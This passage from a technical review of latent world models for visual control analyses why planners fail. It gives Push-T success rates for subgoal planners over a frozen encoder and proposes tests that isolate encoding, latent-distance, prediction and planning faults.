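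The returns cannot confirm this explanation, because the reward loss may have improved other parts of the representation too. Probing both versions for the ball's position would test it directly. A missing ball is also unlikely to explain every failure on this task, because DreamerV3 has to reconstruct the ball as part of the image, yet its return with random frames was only 23.

Average returns can also hide large differences between training runs. R2-Dreamer's average return on ball-in-cup with sequential video was 359, with a standard deviation of 405 over three runs, so at least one run must have done far better than the others. Researchers should therefore compare each run's probe score with that run's return.

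### One encoder with several planners

A probe on encoded latents also cannot detect a bad planner. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra et al., 2026) froze LeWorldModel and added a second model that plans over longer periods. The second model searches over high-level actions, each a code for a sequence of ordinary actions, and outputs intermediate latents as subgoals for LeWorldModel's original planner.

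The table gives success rates in Push-T for goals 25, 50 and 75 steps away. Each figure is the best result from a search over planner settings, averaged over three seeds.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel without subgoals | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Subgoals from unrestricted search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Subgoals from search near training examples | not listed | 48.7% | 32.7% |
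| The same search, with subgoals fixed at the start | not listed | 64.0% | 22.0% |

All four planners use the same frozen encoder, so they would get identical probe scores on the same images. But their success rates at 50 steps range from 38.7% to 64.0%.

To locate the problem, Caselli and colleagues replaced the proposed subgoals with latents of real images from later in the recorded episode. Success at 50 steps rose to 73.3%. The original planner could therefore reach good subgoals, and the main problem was how the added model and its search produced subgoals.

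They then compared the predicted subgoals with the latents from the recorded episode. The first column shows the results for high-level actions encoded from the recording, and the second shows the results for actions the search selected.

| Mean squared error | Recorded actions | Actions selected by the search |
|---|---|---|
| First subgoal | 0.081 | 0.347 |
| Second subgoal | 0.216 | 0.011 |

The search minimises the distance between the last predicted latent and the goal. It found high-level actions whose predicted final latent was almost exactly at the goal, much closer than the one predicted for the actions that had really reached the goal. The intermediate subgoal was poor, so the search had exploited errors in the model.

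When decoded into images, the subgoals from unrestricted search looked diffuse and did not match arrangements that the agent could reach. The decoded subgoals became sharper when Caselli and colleagues kept the search close to high-level actions from the training data. But recognisable subgoals did not guarantee better control. When the subgoals were not fixed at the start, the restricted search reached 48.7% at 50 steps, below the 52.7% for planning without subgoals.

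Shen and colleagues also report different results with the same encoder. One version of ConfigWM uses a single frozen encoder for all three environments. On Push-T with eight distractors, this version succeeded in 25.3% of trials when its projector and dynamics model had trained on scenes with eight distractors, and in 40.7% when they had trained on clean scenes. Since the encoder was the same in both cases, the difference must come from the parts after it.

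### Finding the faulty part

The earlier tests for changed backgrounds look for faults in the encoder, the dynamics model and the distance to the goal. The search can also be at fault, by missing a good plan. Comparing three costs helps to tell these four failures apart. Let $a$ be a sequence of actions, $s_T(a)$ the state it produces in the simulator, $o_T(a)$ the image of that state and $s_g$ the goal state:

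$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{True cost:}\quad & C_{\text{true}}(a) = \text{task distance from } s_T(a) \text{ to } s_g\\
\text{Encoded cost:}\quad & C_{\text{enc}}(a) = \lVert e(o_T(a)) - z_g\rVert^2\\
\text{Predicted cost:}\quad & C_{\text{pred}}(a) = \lVert \hat z_T(a) - z_g\rVert^2
\end{aligned}
$$

The task distance should count only relevant variables, measured in units such as pixels or degrees.

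| Failure | Test that isolates it | Result that indicates the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Train a strong probe on encoded latents, with every state shown under every distractor | The probe cannot recover a relevant variable that a network can recover from the images |
| Latent distance | Rank the same action sequences by $C_{\text{enc}}$ and $C_{\text{true}}$ | The rankings disagree, although a probe can recover the relevant variables |
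| Prediction | Rank the same action sequences by $C_{\text{pred}}$ and $C_{\text{enc}}$ | The rankings disagree |
| Planning | Compare $C_{\text{pred}}$ for the planner's choice and for a sequence known to succeed | The successful sequence has the lower predicted cost, but the search did not find it |

The encoding test should come before the distance test, because an encoder that drops the target's position will usually give bad distances too. In the bouncing-ball scenes, a strong probe for the controlled ball's position would show whether LeWorldModel's encoder had dropped the position or encoded it too weakly to affect the distance. DreamerV3 provides a clearer case of prediction failure, since it loses shape information during rollouts in NoisyShape with plain backgrounds and random positions.

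The prediction test must include the sequences that the planner chooses. A model can rank random sequences correctly and still be wrong about the chosen ones, because the search favours sequences whose cost the model underestimates. In *Mind the Gap*, the subgoal planner's search was good at lowering the predicted cost, but the model's predictions were unreliable for the actions the search selected. Restricting the search helped without any retraining, so the problem came from the combination of model and search.

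DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and STARWM need a different version of these tests because they choose actions with a trained actor and have no goal latent. Predicted rewards and values replace the latent distance, and the actor replaces the search. Researchers could freeze the encoder and dynamics model and train a new actor on encoded latents, using rewards from the real environment. If the new actor does well, the latent contains enough information for the task, and the original fault was in the predicted rollouts or the first actor's training.

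If the new actor also did badly, the researchers could append the true value of the missing variable to each frozen latent and train the actor again. For STARWM on ball-in-cup, they would append the ball's position and velocity. A large rise in return would be strong evidence that the latent lacked usable information about the ball. If the return stayed low, they could train an actor on the simulator's complete state to see whether the actor's training was the problem.
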